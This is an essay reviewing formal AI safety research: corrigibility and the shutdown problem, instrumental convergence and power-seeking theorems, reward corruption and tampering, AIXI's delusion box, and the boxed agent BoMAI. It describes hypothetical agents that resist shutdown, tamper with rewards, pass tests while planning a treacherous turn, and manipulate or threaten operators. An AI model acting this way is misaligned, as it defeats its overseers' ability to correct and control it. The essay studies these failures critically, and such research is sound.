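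The agenda comes closest to the off switch in its work on tolerating mistakes. MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems* treats utility maximisation as part of the problem, because researchers usually take the utility function as given but here would have to design it. Its alternative is an agent that pursues its goals "cautiously", though researchers would have to define what that means. The test case is the *shutdown problem*, which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press.

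Fallenstein's 2015 grant was partly for improving toy models of such agents. Its summary compares them to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 described a multistage rocket and gave the equation for a rocket's motion under ideal conditions, long before anyone built a rocket that could reach space. The comparison is a little generous, because Tsiolkovsky's equation follows from the conservation of momentum, which applies to every rocket, and nobody has found a comparable law for superintelligences.

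### Trusting a smarter successor

MIRI and FLI both singled out self-improvement as an obstacle to verification that ordinary software doesn't face. An AI might improve itself many times, so a proof about the first version is of little use unless it also covers later ones.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system *T*, that the action is safe. It is considering building a smarter successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't check everything the successor would do, because if it could predict every action, the successor would not be any smarter. So it has to argue in general terms that the successor will do only what *T* proves safe, and that whatever *T* proves safe is safe.

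The second half of that argument fails. By Löb's theorem, if *T* can prove the sentence "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *T* can prove *S*. A version of *T* that could prove this sentence for every *S* would therefore prove every sentence, including false ones, and so would prove that any action is safe. The agent could still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but that successor could only approve one that reasons in a still weaker system, and later successors would soon be unable to prove much of interest.

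By 2015 logicians had partial solutions on paper. Ramana Kumar proposed to implement them in software, because existing proof-checking programs gave little support for this kind of self-referential reasoning. The project would have produced a running toy model and a clearer idea of which tools were missing.

A team at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, proposed abandoning proofs. In its summary in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the team objected that proofs rest on idealised assumptions, are limited by Löb's theorem, and require either great foresight or an impossibly long search to find provably beneficial changes. The team preferred systems that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep those that experience supports. It promised a method for guiding such a system's growth and testing whether the system keeps to its constraints under pressure.

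The objections are fair, but the alternative also has problems. A system planning a treacherous turn would pass the tests, and people may later be unable to undo a change that was reversible when they made it. The team's best hope is to start before the system has learned to recognise a test.

### Hutter's extension of Universal AI

Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, had already mathematically defined an ideal agent, AIXI. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* compares it to a chess computer with unlimited computing power, which plays perfectly by checking every combination of moves. AIXI evaluates the consequences of every possible action in every possible universe, giving each universe a weight.

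Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, lists Hutter's project among ten in the second round, with a recommended grant of $276,000. In his abstract, published in the Future of Life Institute's *The Control Problem for Universal AI* (2023), Hutter calls his theory the first and so far only mathematically rigorous top-down approach to formalising general intelligence. According to the abstract, the theory's ideal agent does not model itself reliably or explore safely, the theory covers only a single agent, and it is unclear how to give the agent goals that match human values. These are gaps in Hutter's theory, and they do not show how much work others had done on control.

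MIRI's agenda had raised most of these points four years earlier. The field had also grown in the meantime. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) listed a significant number of safety problems and surveyed recent attempts to solve them. Hutter promised an extended theory that would "enable formal investigations into the Control Problem". By that standard, a definition of an agent embedded in its world would count as a success even if the agent turned out to be uncontrollable.

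### Matching the eight methods

MIRI's problems correspond only loosely to Bostrom's methods. For example, an agent that reasons badly about its successors is dangerous whether its developers have boxed it or given it modest goals. Some projects funded by the 2015 grants match Bostrom's methods more closely, including some by researchers whose main subject was not superintelligence.

David Parkes proposed to apply *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested parties bring about a good outcome. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, no bidder gains by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to them. Bostrom's incentive methods need this mathematics, but it assumes that someone can enforce the rules, and Parkes had in mind a society of many AIs with different owners. Seth Herd planned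 to measure *motivational drift*, how far a system with brain-like motives departs from them as it learns. Augmentation lacks this measure.

Fuxin Li wanted image-recognition systems to estimate their confidence in each prediction, so that a robot could avoid a dangerous manoeuvre when confidence is low. This is a tripwire for unintentional errors, but a system planning a treacherous turn might be confident and so not trigger it. Another project, on planning algorithms, aimed to limit harmful side effects, which is part of what domesticity requires.

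For indirect normativity, the main idea was to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Most algorithms for this assume that people choose optimally, so if someone put off a tax return and was fined, such an algorithm might infer that he wanted to pay the fine. In the Future of Life Institute's summaries, Owain Evans proposes developing algorithms that allow for such lapses and comparing their inferences with people's own judgments. The comparison would have given a clear, measurable result, but about people's present wishes rather than the idealised ones that coherent extrapolated volition requires.

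Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed earlier proposals in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), which they wrote too early to take account of Bostrom's book. They rated confinement among the most promising for the medium term and value learning among the most promising for the long term, and both attracted technical proposals. Of the methods in the table below, only stunting has no heading in either FLI's survey or MIRI's agenda.

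| Bostrom's method | Mathematical object | Software | Where the proposal appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | formal specification of the underlying machine | containers; verified system code such as seL4 | FLI's priorities and survey |
| Incentives | mechanism design | algorithms for groups of learning agents | Parkes's grant |
| Stunting | **not taken up** | **not taken up** | no heading in the survey or MIRI's agenda |
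| Tripwires | confidence estimate for each prediction | safeguards that hold a robot back | Li's grant; a heading in the survey |
| Direct specification | requirement ψ, proved under assumption φ | verification tools such as KeYmaera | FLI's priorities; Platzer's grant |
| Domesticity | constraints on side effects | planning algorithms that respect them | a 2015 grant; a heading in the survey |
| Indirect normativity | preferences inferred from behaviour | algorithms that allow for human error | FLI's survey; Evans's grant |
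| Augmentation | drift from the initial motives | simulation of a brain-like motivational system | Herd's grant |

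## Formal models of why an agent would resist control

The laundry robot blocked its switch because of the particular numbers in its table. The case that control is hard depends on a much more general claim, which predates Bostrom's book. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that highly capable AI systems of almost any design would have incentives to preserve themselves, keep their present goals, improve themselves and amass resources. He called these the "basic AI drives". Bostrom refined the idea into instrumental convergence and added better technology to the list.

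The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom's wording combines two claims. The first is that having these things would help an agent with a wide range of goals. The second, that agents are likely to pursue them, doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire would help most of us get what we want, but few of us try to become one, because the attempt takes years and will probably fail. Resisting control is something an agent does, so a theorem about it has to establish the second claim.

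### Taking resources from a region the agent ignores

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the world into regions. At each step the agent draws on a pool of resources to act in every region, and each action may require resources, use them up or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of one term per region, and each term depends only on that region's final state. The agent follows the feasible plan with the highest utility. It is *indifferent* to a region if it values all of that region's final states equally.

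The theorems concern what the agent does in such a region, where people might live. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for the region that may need some resources to start but uses none of them up and yields new ones. If the agent's best overall plan leaves enough resources idle to start a cheap lunch, then at least one optimal plan takes something from the region, though another may leave it alone. The second theorem has a stronger conclusion. If the new resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could have done without them, every optimal plan takes something. The third theorem extends this conclusion to an agent that cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to the agent.

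Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to get a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose people live in a region that reads 101, the pattern they want, and the only other region reads 000. An agent that cares only about the other region burns all three of the people's bits and uses the energy to turn 000 into 111, for a score of 3. If it left the people alone, it could score only 1, by burning one 0 and using the energy to turn another into a 1. An agent that instead values a 1 in the people's region twice as highly as a 1 elsewhere changes their 101 to 111, so they still lose the pattern they wanted.

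In the model, the agent keeps taking resources until taking more would use up more than it yields, even when plenty are available elsewhere. This counters some critics' argument that a powerful AI would ignore us because space holds far more resources than Earth. The agent does trade, as others expected such an AI to do with us, but only while trade brings in more than force would.

However, the second theorem applies only if extra resources improve the result. If the other region had read 111 from the start, the agent would have had no use for the energy. Delay also carries no penalty in the model, because only the final state counts. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for that agent to stop and stockpile resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also concede that their agent is more or less omniscient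 and stands outside the world it acts on, so a modeller who wants it to be able to "die" has to add special rules. The model is therefore better suited to explaining why an agent would seize resources than why it would resist shutdown.

### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes and does not model resources. Its theorem requires a definition of what it means for "most" goals to favour an action, and a small example shows how to count those goals.

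Suppose an agent can either enter an off state that it can't leave or go down a corridor and choose one of three rooms, where it will stay for good. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the agent maximises its average reward over a very long time, so only the state where it ends up matters. It therefore heads for whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for about three in four reward functions. With 99 rooms, it would be optimal for 99 in 100.

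The agent usually avoids shutdown because the off state is only one of the places where it could end up. This happens even though nobody has given it a wish to survive and its off state can have a high reward, like the laundry robot's credit of 10 for each hour off. The agent does have to be patient and able to choose its door. If it cared only about the next step, it would compare the off state with the corridor and be equally likely to prefer either. If chance picked the room, it would compare the off state's reward with the average of the three rooms' rewards, and for any symmetric distribution the odds would again be even.

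Turner and colleagues measure this ability to choose with a quantity they call POWER, the best average reward the agent can get from a state onwards, averaged over reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a POWER of 1/2 and the corridor has 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three draws. An action that leads to more POWER is usually more likely to be optimal, but not always. They construct a case in which the action that leads to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

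Real designers don't draw rewards independently, and the final version of the theorem relies on a symmetry instead of that assumption. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be arranged on the four end states in 24 ways, and the off state has the top reward in six of them. Swapping its reward with the first room's in each of those six gives six different arrangements in which the agent avoids shutdown, so the arrangements that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that favour avoiding it. Swaps with the other two rooms bring the number that favour avoiding shutdown to 18.

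The condition is that one branch's outcomes include a copy of the other's once the states are relabeled. When it holds, the argument works for any reward function, because it compares that function only with versions that shuffle the same rewards among the states. "Most" therefore means most of these shuffled versions. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where dying leads to one "game over" state and staying alive keeps thousands of other endings available. Most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

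Designers don't pick a shuffle at random. Turner and colleagues accept this, but reply that it may still be hard to find shuffles that don't reward dangerous power-seeking. The count also depends on how the modeller defines the states. Suppose the agent can choose whether to be off with the laundry done, half done or untouched, and the model treats these as three separate states. There are then as many off states as rooms, so only half of the shuffles favour avoiding shutdown.

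### Optimal policies and trained systems

The theorem describes agents that follow optimal policies. Turner and colleagues warned that trained systems rarely follow optimal policies, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, though they expected the main conclusions to generalise.

Turner later became much more critical of this work. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal explanation of the theorem, calling the explanation correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that the theorem treats reward as the agent's goal, whereas in training reward is a signal that a program uses to adjust the system's internal settings. The trained system may pursue something else or nothing in particular. For example, a robot rewarded for doing laundry might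 only have learned a routine, and we can't determine whether that routine includes blocking an off switch by counting reward functions.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) tried to repair the argument by replacing optimality with a weaker condition. They considered decision-making procedures ranging from optimal to random and found that many of them are *retargetable*, meaning roughly that someone can redirect them from one outcome to another by changing a setting, such as the goal used in training. If a procedure can be pointed at any one of the three rooms as easily as at the off state, the swapping argument still works, and most settings lead to a room. The weaker condition covers many more systems, but the argument still gives every setting equal weight, and experiments have to establish what trained models do when someone tries to switch them off.

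### How much convergence there is

Gallow's objection is separate because he grants that the agent is perfectly rational. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assumes, for the sake of argument, that she has desires and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He has doubts about both assumptions, and a system trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. He then asks which of her choices we could predict.

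For any two options in a one-off decision, Sia's desires are as likely to favour the first as the second. When she has more options, or further choices to make later, Gallow finds three biases. One is that she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In his illustration with three options, she has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable. This bias gives little support to Bostrom's list, and may even make self-improvement less likely, since Sia can't easily foresee what she would do with a better mind.

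The next bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new ones that will make her choose *a*. Two of the three possible results require her to keep her desires. If her attitudes to the three are independent draws from one distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this, arguing that rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, so an agent that drops a goal hasn't failed to do anything rationality required.

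Finally, Sia favours options that leave her more choices later, which is essentially what Turner and colleagues found. Gallow denies that this amounts to self-preservation. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her and otherwise returns her to the same choice. Playing leads to more choices, so a Sia with random desires will probably play.

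Gallow's mathematics is largely compatible with the power-seeking theorem, but he disputes what conclusions a bias can support. For example, people asked to pick a number between one and a billion prefer round ones, but it would be foolish to bet that someone will pick 500,000,000. Gallow also thinks that earlier models leave out desires about the acts themselves. An agent that loves calculating the digits of π may not want to stop in order to disempower humanity, but an agent that cares only about how each region ends up can't have that preference. He concludes that the convergence thesis is mostly false, and that what remains gives at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a version of the thesis strong enough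 to support the conclusion people draw from it.

In reply, *The Veto Variable* (2026) derives an incentive to avoid human override without assuming any distribution over goals. But it notes that a prediction requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends convergence but acknowledges that it often predicts nothing, because many options can't be ranked by how much power they give. It says predictions should be better when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That seems right, since almost every end state then lies on one branch, as in the 99-room example. Even then, an agent that is unlikely to succeed may have too much to lose by trying.

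### Testing for dangerous goals

In practice, developers train and test a system rather than choosing its goals at random. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask whether a test could exclude every disastrous goal. Their test is better than any real one because it checks the agent's values directly, so the agent can't pass by pretending, as it would in a treacherous turn.

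In the simplest version, the world has finitely many states, and people and the agent each assign every state a value between 0 and 1. The agent passes if it disagrees with people about at most a fraction β of the states. It then optimises the world, which becomes increasingly likely to end up in the states the agent values most as its optimising power *k* grows. The agent's values are *catastrophic* if, in the limit, the expected value for people falls to the lowest possible level, whatever optimisation method the agent uses.

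Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two railway switches. The trains crash if both switches turn. The agent agrees with people about three of the four settings but gives the crash a value of 1, so it passes any test that allows disagreement about a quarter of the settings. The last three columns show the probability of each result under one standard method, which starts from equal chances and multiplies each by e^(*k* × the agent's value for that result).

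| Setting | Value to people | Value to agent | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 23% | 4% |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 17% | 0.2% |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 | 25% | 31% | 70% |

The expected value for people barely changes at first, from 0.50 to 0.49, and then falls to 0.26 at *k* = 10.

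If people consider no state perfect, some catastrophic set of values will pass unless the test allows no errors. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and an error about one of them is enough for catastrophe. The test can be looser if people consider many states perfect, because a catastrophic agent then has to undervalue all of those states as well as overvalue the worst one. If people consider 300 of 1,000 states perfect and their values take at least three levels, a test that allows 300 errors still rules out total catastrophe, though not lesser losses.

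When the states form a continuum, no such test is strict enough. Cross and colleagues take people's values and add a spike of high value at the worst state, so thin that the test will almost never sample it. A powerful optimiser will still find the spike and bring about the worst state.

In a third version, the test guarantees that the agent cares about everything people care about, and it may differ from them only in how it makes trade-offs. Partial catastrophe is possible exactly when, in some state that people consider terrible, nothing can improve without something else getting worse. For example, a restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction might serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

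These theorems show that bad values can pass, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues admit that the spike is not very natural. They also say that estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the values that training produces, which their model lacks. Because the catastrophes also depend on extreme optimisation, the researchers suggest designs such as *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best. If the agent with 20 switches is wrong about a single setting and picks at random from its top 1%, it will choose that setting about once in 10,000 times.

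## Universal AI: the control problem for an ideal learning agent

The agents in these models know from the start how their world works. A superintelligence would have to learn this, and it might also learn things its designers would prefer it not to know, such as where its rewards come from. Universal AI, the theory that Marcus Hutter's Future of Life Institute grant was meant to extend, describes an agent called AIXI, which begins with almost no knowledge and can learn about any world a computer could simulate.

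### AIXI in one line

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle *k*, AIXI performs an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₖ. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The exchange lasts for *m* cycles, which is AIXI's whole lifetime. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing each action:

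aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The curly brackets show what each max or Σ ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- *q* is a computer program, and each program is one hypothesis about the environment. The last sum includes only programs that, given AIXI's actions, output exactly the observations and rewards in question, both those AIXI has already received and the possible future ones it is considering.
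- ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the program's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations but keeps every explanation that fits.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end of AIXI's life.
- Each Σ averages over what the environment might do next, and each max picks AIXI's best reply. They alternate because AIXI will see the result of one action before it chooses another.
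- "arg max" selects the action that begins the best plan.

Suppose AIXI has one action left and only two programs fit its history, of 10 and 12 bits. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, which normalise to probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the shorter program is right, the left lever gives a reward of 5 and the right lever 3. If the longer one is right, the left lever gives 0 and the right lever 10. The left lever has an expected reward of 0.8 × 5 = 4 and the right lever 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4, so AIXI pulls the right lever, even though the left lever is better under the more likely program. If it had more cycles left, it could also use the reward to rule out one of the programs.

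Hutter argues that AIXI is a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem. No other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. He also asks what would happen if someone put AIXI in a humanoid robot and let it loose, with rewards that depended partly on its battery level and partly on a teacher. He thinks it would probably improve itself, and copy itself if it believed the copies would serve its goals. He says it could get more reward by manipulating or threatening the teacher. He thinks it would likely not hack its own reward system, the way a person might take drugs, because an early death would leave it with little reward in the long run. But he cites Ring and Orseau, who had argued the opposite.

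### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau imagined a *delusion box*, a function that replaces each of an agent's observations with another before it reaches the agent. The agent can choose whether to use it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) outlines their argument. An agent that maximises reward will use the box, because it then gets the highest possible reward, 1, at every step, whereas without the box it gets less than 1 on average.

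The agent can have reason to search for such a box without being sure it exists. Suppose it gets a reward of 0.7 per step for doing its task, puts the chance of a box at 1%, and could settle the question by searching for ten steps, giving up 7 in reward. If its life lasts 10,000 steps, a box would add 0.3 per step for the remaining 9,990 steps, or about 3,000. The expected gain from searching is then about 30, so the agent searches. Over 1,000 steps the expected gain is only about 3, which is less than the reward it would give up, so it keeps doing its task.

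Hutter's point about death limits this argument but isn't very comforting. A deluded agent that neglects its battery loses its future rewards, so a far-sighted agent would secure its power supply first, and perhaps protect itself from anyone likely to take the box away.

Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion for agents that seek a goal and for agents that seek to predict their observations, since the box can make observations very easy to predict. However, they concluded that an agent that seeks knowledge would not consistently use the box. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) objects that knowledge-seeking agents are too specialised to be a general remedy. It also points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs and are not specific to AIXI.

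*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this kind, implements the idea in a small grid world. One tile lets the agent replace every later reward with the largest number the program can handle, about 10^16, which is far larger than any ordinary reward in the grid. The demonstration makes the problem easy to see, but it is weak evidence about other systems because its designers put the tile there and chose an agent that maximises reward.

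### Changing its own goals

The delusion box doesn't change the agent itself, but a capable agent might also rewrite its own goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied when an agent would want to do this. In their model, each action determines both what the agent does in the world and the utility function (or policy) it will have at the next step. They assume the agent can make any such change at any time.

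Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. Whether it uses the command depends on how its designers defined the value of a plan. Suppose utility one step later counts for 0.9 as much, so that a steady utility of 1 is worth 10 in total. Playing properly gives an average of 0.6 per step by the original standard, and an agent that no longer cares about chess manages 0.1. Counting from the next move, the three definitions in the paper give these values:

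| Type of agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later moves to come from | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goal it will have then | either policy, with the same result | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present goal | its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present goal | the policy it will have then | 6 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the result in each row holds generally. The hedonistic agent always acts optimally by adopting the goal that everything satisfies. It might then care only about surviving to enjoy this, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone switches it off. The ignorant agent doesn't notice that changing its goal will change what it does, so it is indifferent to such changes and may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent is safe from these failures. Every policy it might adopt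 still acts optimally by the original goal, at least in the situations the agent actually reaches.

Omohundro's claim that agents preserve their goals therefore depends on whether an agent foresees what a change to its goal would do and judges the result by its current goal. The realistic agent is the safest in the table, but it will resist if the designers got its original goal wrong and try to correct it. If they meant it to learn its goal gradually, it will have an incentive to stop learning. If they made it explore unfamiliar options at some loss to itself, it may remove that habit too.

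The theorem also protects only the goal, not the information the agent uses to judge whether it has achieved it. A realistic chess player could leave its utility function alone and tamper with the program that reports the score. To address this problem, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that an agent treat reward as evidence about a utility function it has to learn. They also constrained the agent's actions to remove its incentive to hijack the reward signal. The constraint refers only to the agent's own beliefs, so nobody has to list which actions count as hijacking.

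### When the reward is wrong

Reward can be bad evidence of what the designers want even if nobody has hijacked it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives every state a true reward, which reflects what the designers want, and an observed reward, which the agent receives. A *corruption function* turns the true reward into the observed one. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a boat-racing game got a high observed reward by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, though it lost every race.

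An agent's failure can be measured by its *regret*, the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knows the truth. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which a true reward of *r* becomes 1 − *r*, but the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore acts the same way in both worlds, and doing well in one means doing badly in the other.

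To make progress, the designers have to assume something about the corruption. Consider a household robot that can stand in the living room or the shower, where each place has a true reward of 0 or 1. It observes 0 in the living room and 1 in the shower, where water may have short-circuited its sensor. There are four possibilities:

| True reward, living room | True reward, shower | Where the reward is corrupt |
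|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | nowhere |
| 0 | 0 | shower |
| 1 | 1 | living room |
| 1 | 0 | both |

If the robot knows that at most one place is corrupt, it can rule out the last row. It still can't tell whether the shower is any good, but the shower is never the worse choice. If both places may be corrupt, the robot could be in the worst place in the house. Everitt and colleagues construct larger cases in which at most two states are corrupt, many states are good and the agent can move freely between them all. With ten such states, an agent can receive a true reward of 0.1 forever while another state offers 1. An agent designed to seek true reward does no better in these cases, because the observed reward is its only evidence.

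The remedy is to let the agent learn about the rewards of states other than the one it is in. Suppose the robot receives a report on both rooms in each room, and both reports give the living room a reward of 0 and the shower a reward of 1. The reports could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt, so if at most one is, they must be right. If the reports disagreed, the robot could not know which to believe. In general, if at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by majority vote if it can observe that reward from more than 2*q* states. It can also learn the true reward by observing it from one state it knows to be safe.

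Such reports could come from a supervisor's behaviour, careful human evaluations, or stories that convey what people value. But the vote works only if each error is specific to the agent's current location. If a supervisor made the same mistake everywhere, the wrong answer would win the vote. An agent might also find a place where it hears only stories about its own greatness. The model also fixes *q* in advance, but a capable agent might be able to corrupt more than *q* places.

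### Reading incentives from a diagram

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use a *causal influence diagram* to test whether an agent has a reason to tamper, which is quicker than working out an optimal policy. The diagram is a network in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for what it maximises and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

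An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if the agent can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. Affecting something can therefore be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. In the laundry robot's diagram, for example, the decision to block has an arrow to the state of the switch, which has an arrow to later rewards. The robot has no reason to touch a neighbour's lawn if no arrow leads from the lawn to the rewards.

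A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. The laundry robot's diagram is the same whether the chance of a switch-off is 20% or 10%, but over two hours the robot blocks in only one of those cases. As Everitt and colleagues explain, a diagram can establish that an instrumental goal is absent but never that it is present. Establishing absence is usually more useful for safety, since the result doesn't depend on the numbers or on how capable the agent is.

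They apply the method to *reward tampering*, which means gaining reward by interfering with how reward is produced or measured instead of doing the intended task. Their running example is an agent that earns a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses one for each rock. It might rewrite the program that calculates its score so that rocks also earn points, or feed the unaltered program false information about where the rocks are. Blocking a correction to the program also counts as tampering. The circling boat did not tamper with its reward, because it exploited a badly chosen score without interfering with the scoring process.

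One design principle in the paper is that the agent plans with its current reward function. A future reward function then has no direct effect on what the agent maximises, so the agent gains nothing by installing a more generous one. An indirect effect may remain, because a new reward function would change the agent's later decisions, and those would affect how many diamonds it collects. This indirect effect gives the realistic chess player its reason to resist correction.

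The diagram itself is an assumption about the world. If the designers leave out an arrow, the missing incentive tells them nothing.

### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to use physical isolation to remove an agent's incentive to influence the outside world. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), chooses actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens and BoMAI gets 0 for every remaining step.

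The intuitive argument is that BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then its rewards for the episode are final. It therefore gains nothing from power outside the room, even if it knows exactly how to get it. The design combines two of Bostrom's methods, boxing and domesticity. Because it removes BoMAI's reason to use its outside influence rather than limiting that influence, nobody has to measure how much a message could influence its reader, which is one difficulty with boxing.

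But BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and it could learn the wrong thing. It might conclude that its reward is the number the operator types, or that its reward is the number in a certain memory cell of the computer. The two hypotheses make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the cell. Under the memory-cell hypothesis, BoMAI could expect more reward from tricking the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later overwrites the cell.

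Cohen and colleagues address this by changing the prior, the weights BoMAI gives to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. Each hypothesis is a program that may use only a fixed number of memory cells during an episode but as many as it needs between episodes. For every cell in the fixed allowance, the prior multiplies the program's weight by β, a number below 1. A program that treats the operator's typing as the reward needs to track only the room during an episode, and can work out what happened outside after the episode ends. A program that makes the episode's rewards depend on outside events has to model those events during the episode, which should take more memory. If it needs ten more cells and predicts equally well, its relative weight falls by a factor of about a thousand when β is 0.5, and ten billion when β is 0.1.

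They call a world-model *benign* if its rewards don't depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. Their safety theorem is that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor. BoMAI hands some whole episodes to this mentor, more often when it expects to learn more. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it can learn only a finite amount, and the probability that it consults the mentor falls towards zero.

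The results assume that BoMAI starts with some weight on the true hypothesis about the world and on the true hypothesis about how the mentor acts. Cohen and colleagues can meet this condition by including every computable hypothesis, provided that the world is computable, perhaps with some randomness. But BoMAI then has to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives, and they call it "wildly intractable".

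The safety theorem also assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. The paper doesn't prove this, but it reports that among the better agents on a public leaderboard, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This evidence makes the assumption plausible but is far from proving that it holds for all possible programs.

The harsh penalty that makes BoMAI safe in the long run also weakens the bound on how often it consults its mentor. That bound has the true world-model's prior weight in the denominator, and the penalty shrinks this weight. If the true world-model needs 1,000 cells during an episode, setting β to 0.1 gives it a weight with about a thousand zeros after the decimal point, so the bound allows an astronomical number of consultations. The safety theorem also gives no time by which BoMAI will settle on benign models.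 For the period before it does, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument that, long before BoMAI knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, it will have learned that opening the door ends its rewards.

An unambitious agent can also give bad answers. BoMAI has a reason to convince the operator, but it has a reason to be correct only if the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues think people could correct this by trial and error, for instance by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the last proposal. They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward, but it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This argument seems right for explicit threats, but it is less reassuring if the operator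 believes a faulty reactor design and carries it out of the room.

### Pessimism, mentors and other goals

AIXI's behavior depends heavily on its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a framework for multi-agent learning, reviews results showing that with a bad prior, AIXI never comes to act optimally. For example, if the prior gives great weight to a world where any departure from routine means zero reward forever, AIXI may never depart from its routine and so never discover its mistake. Adding deliberate exploration can help, but exploring is dangerous when some mistakes are permanent. Recent work continues to combine learning agents with human mentors.

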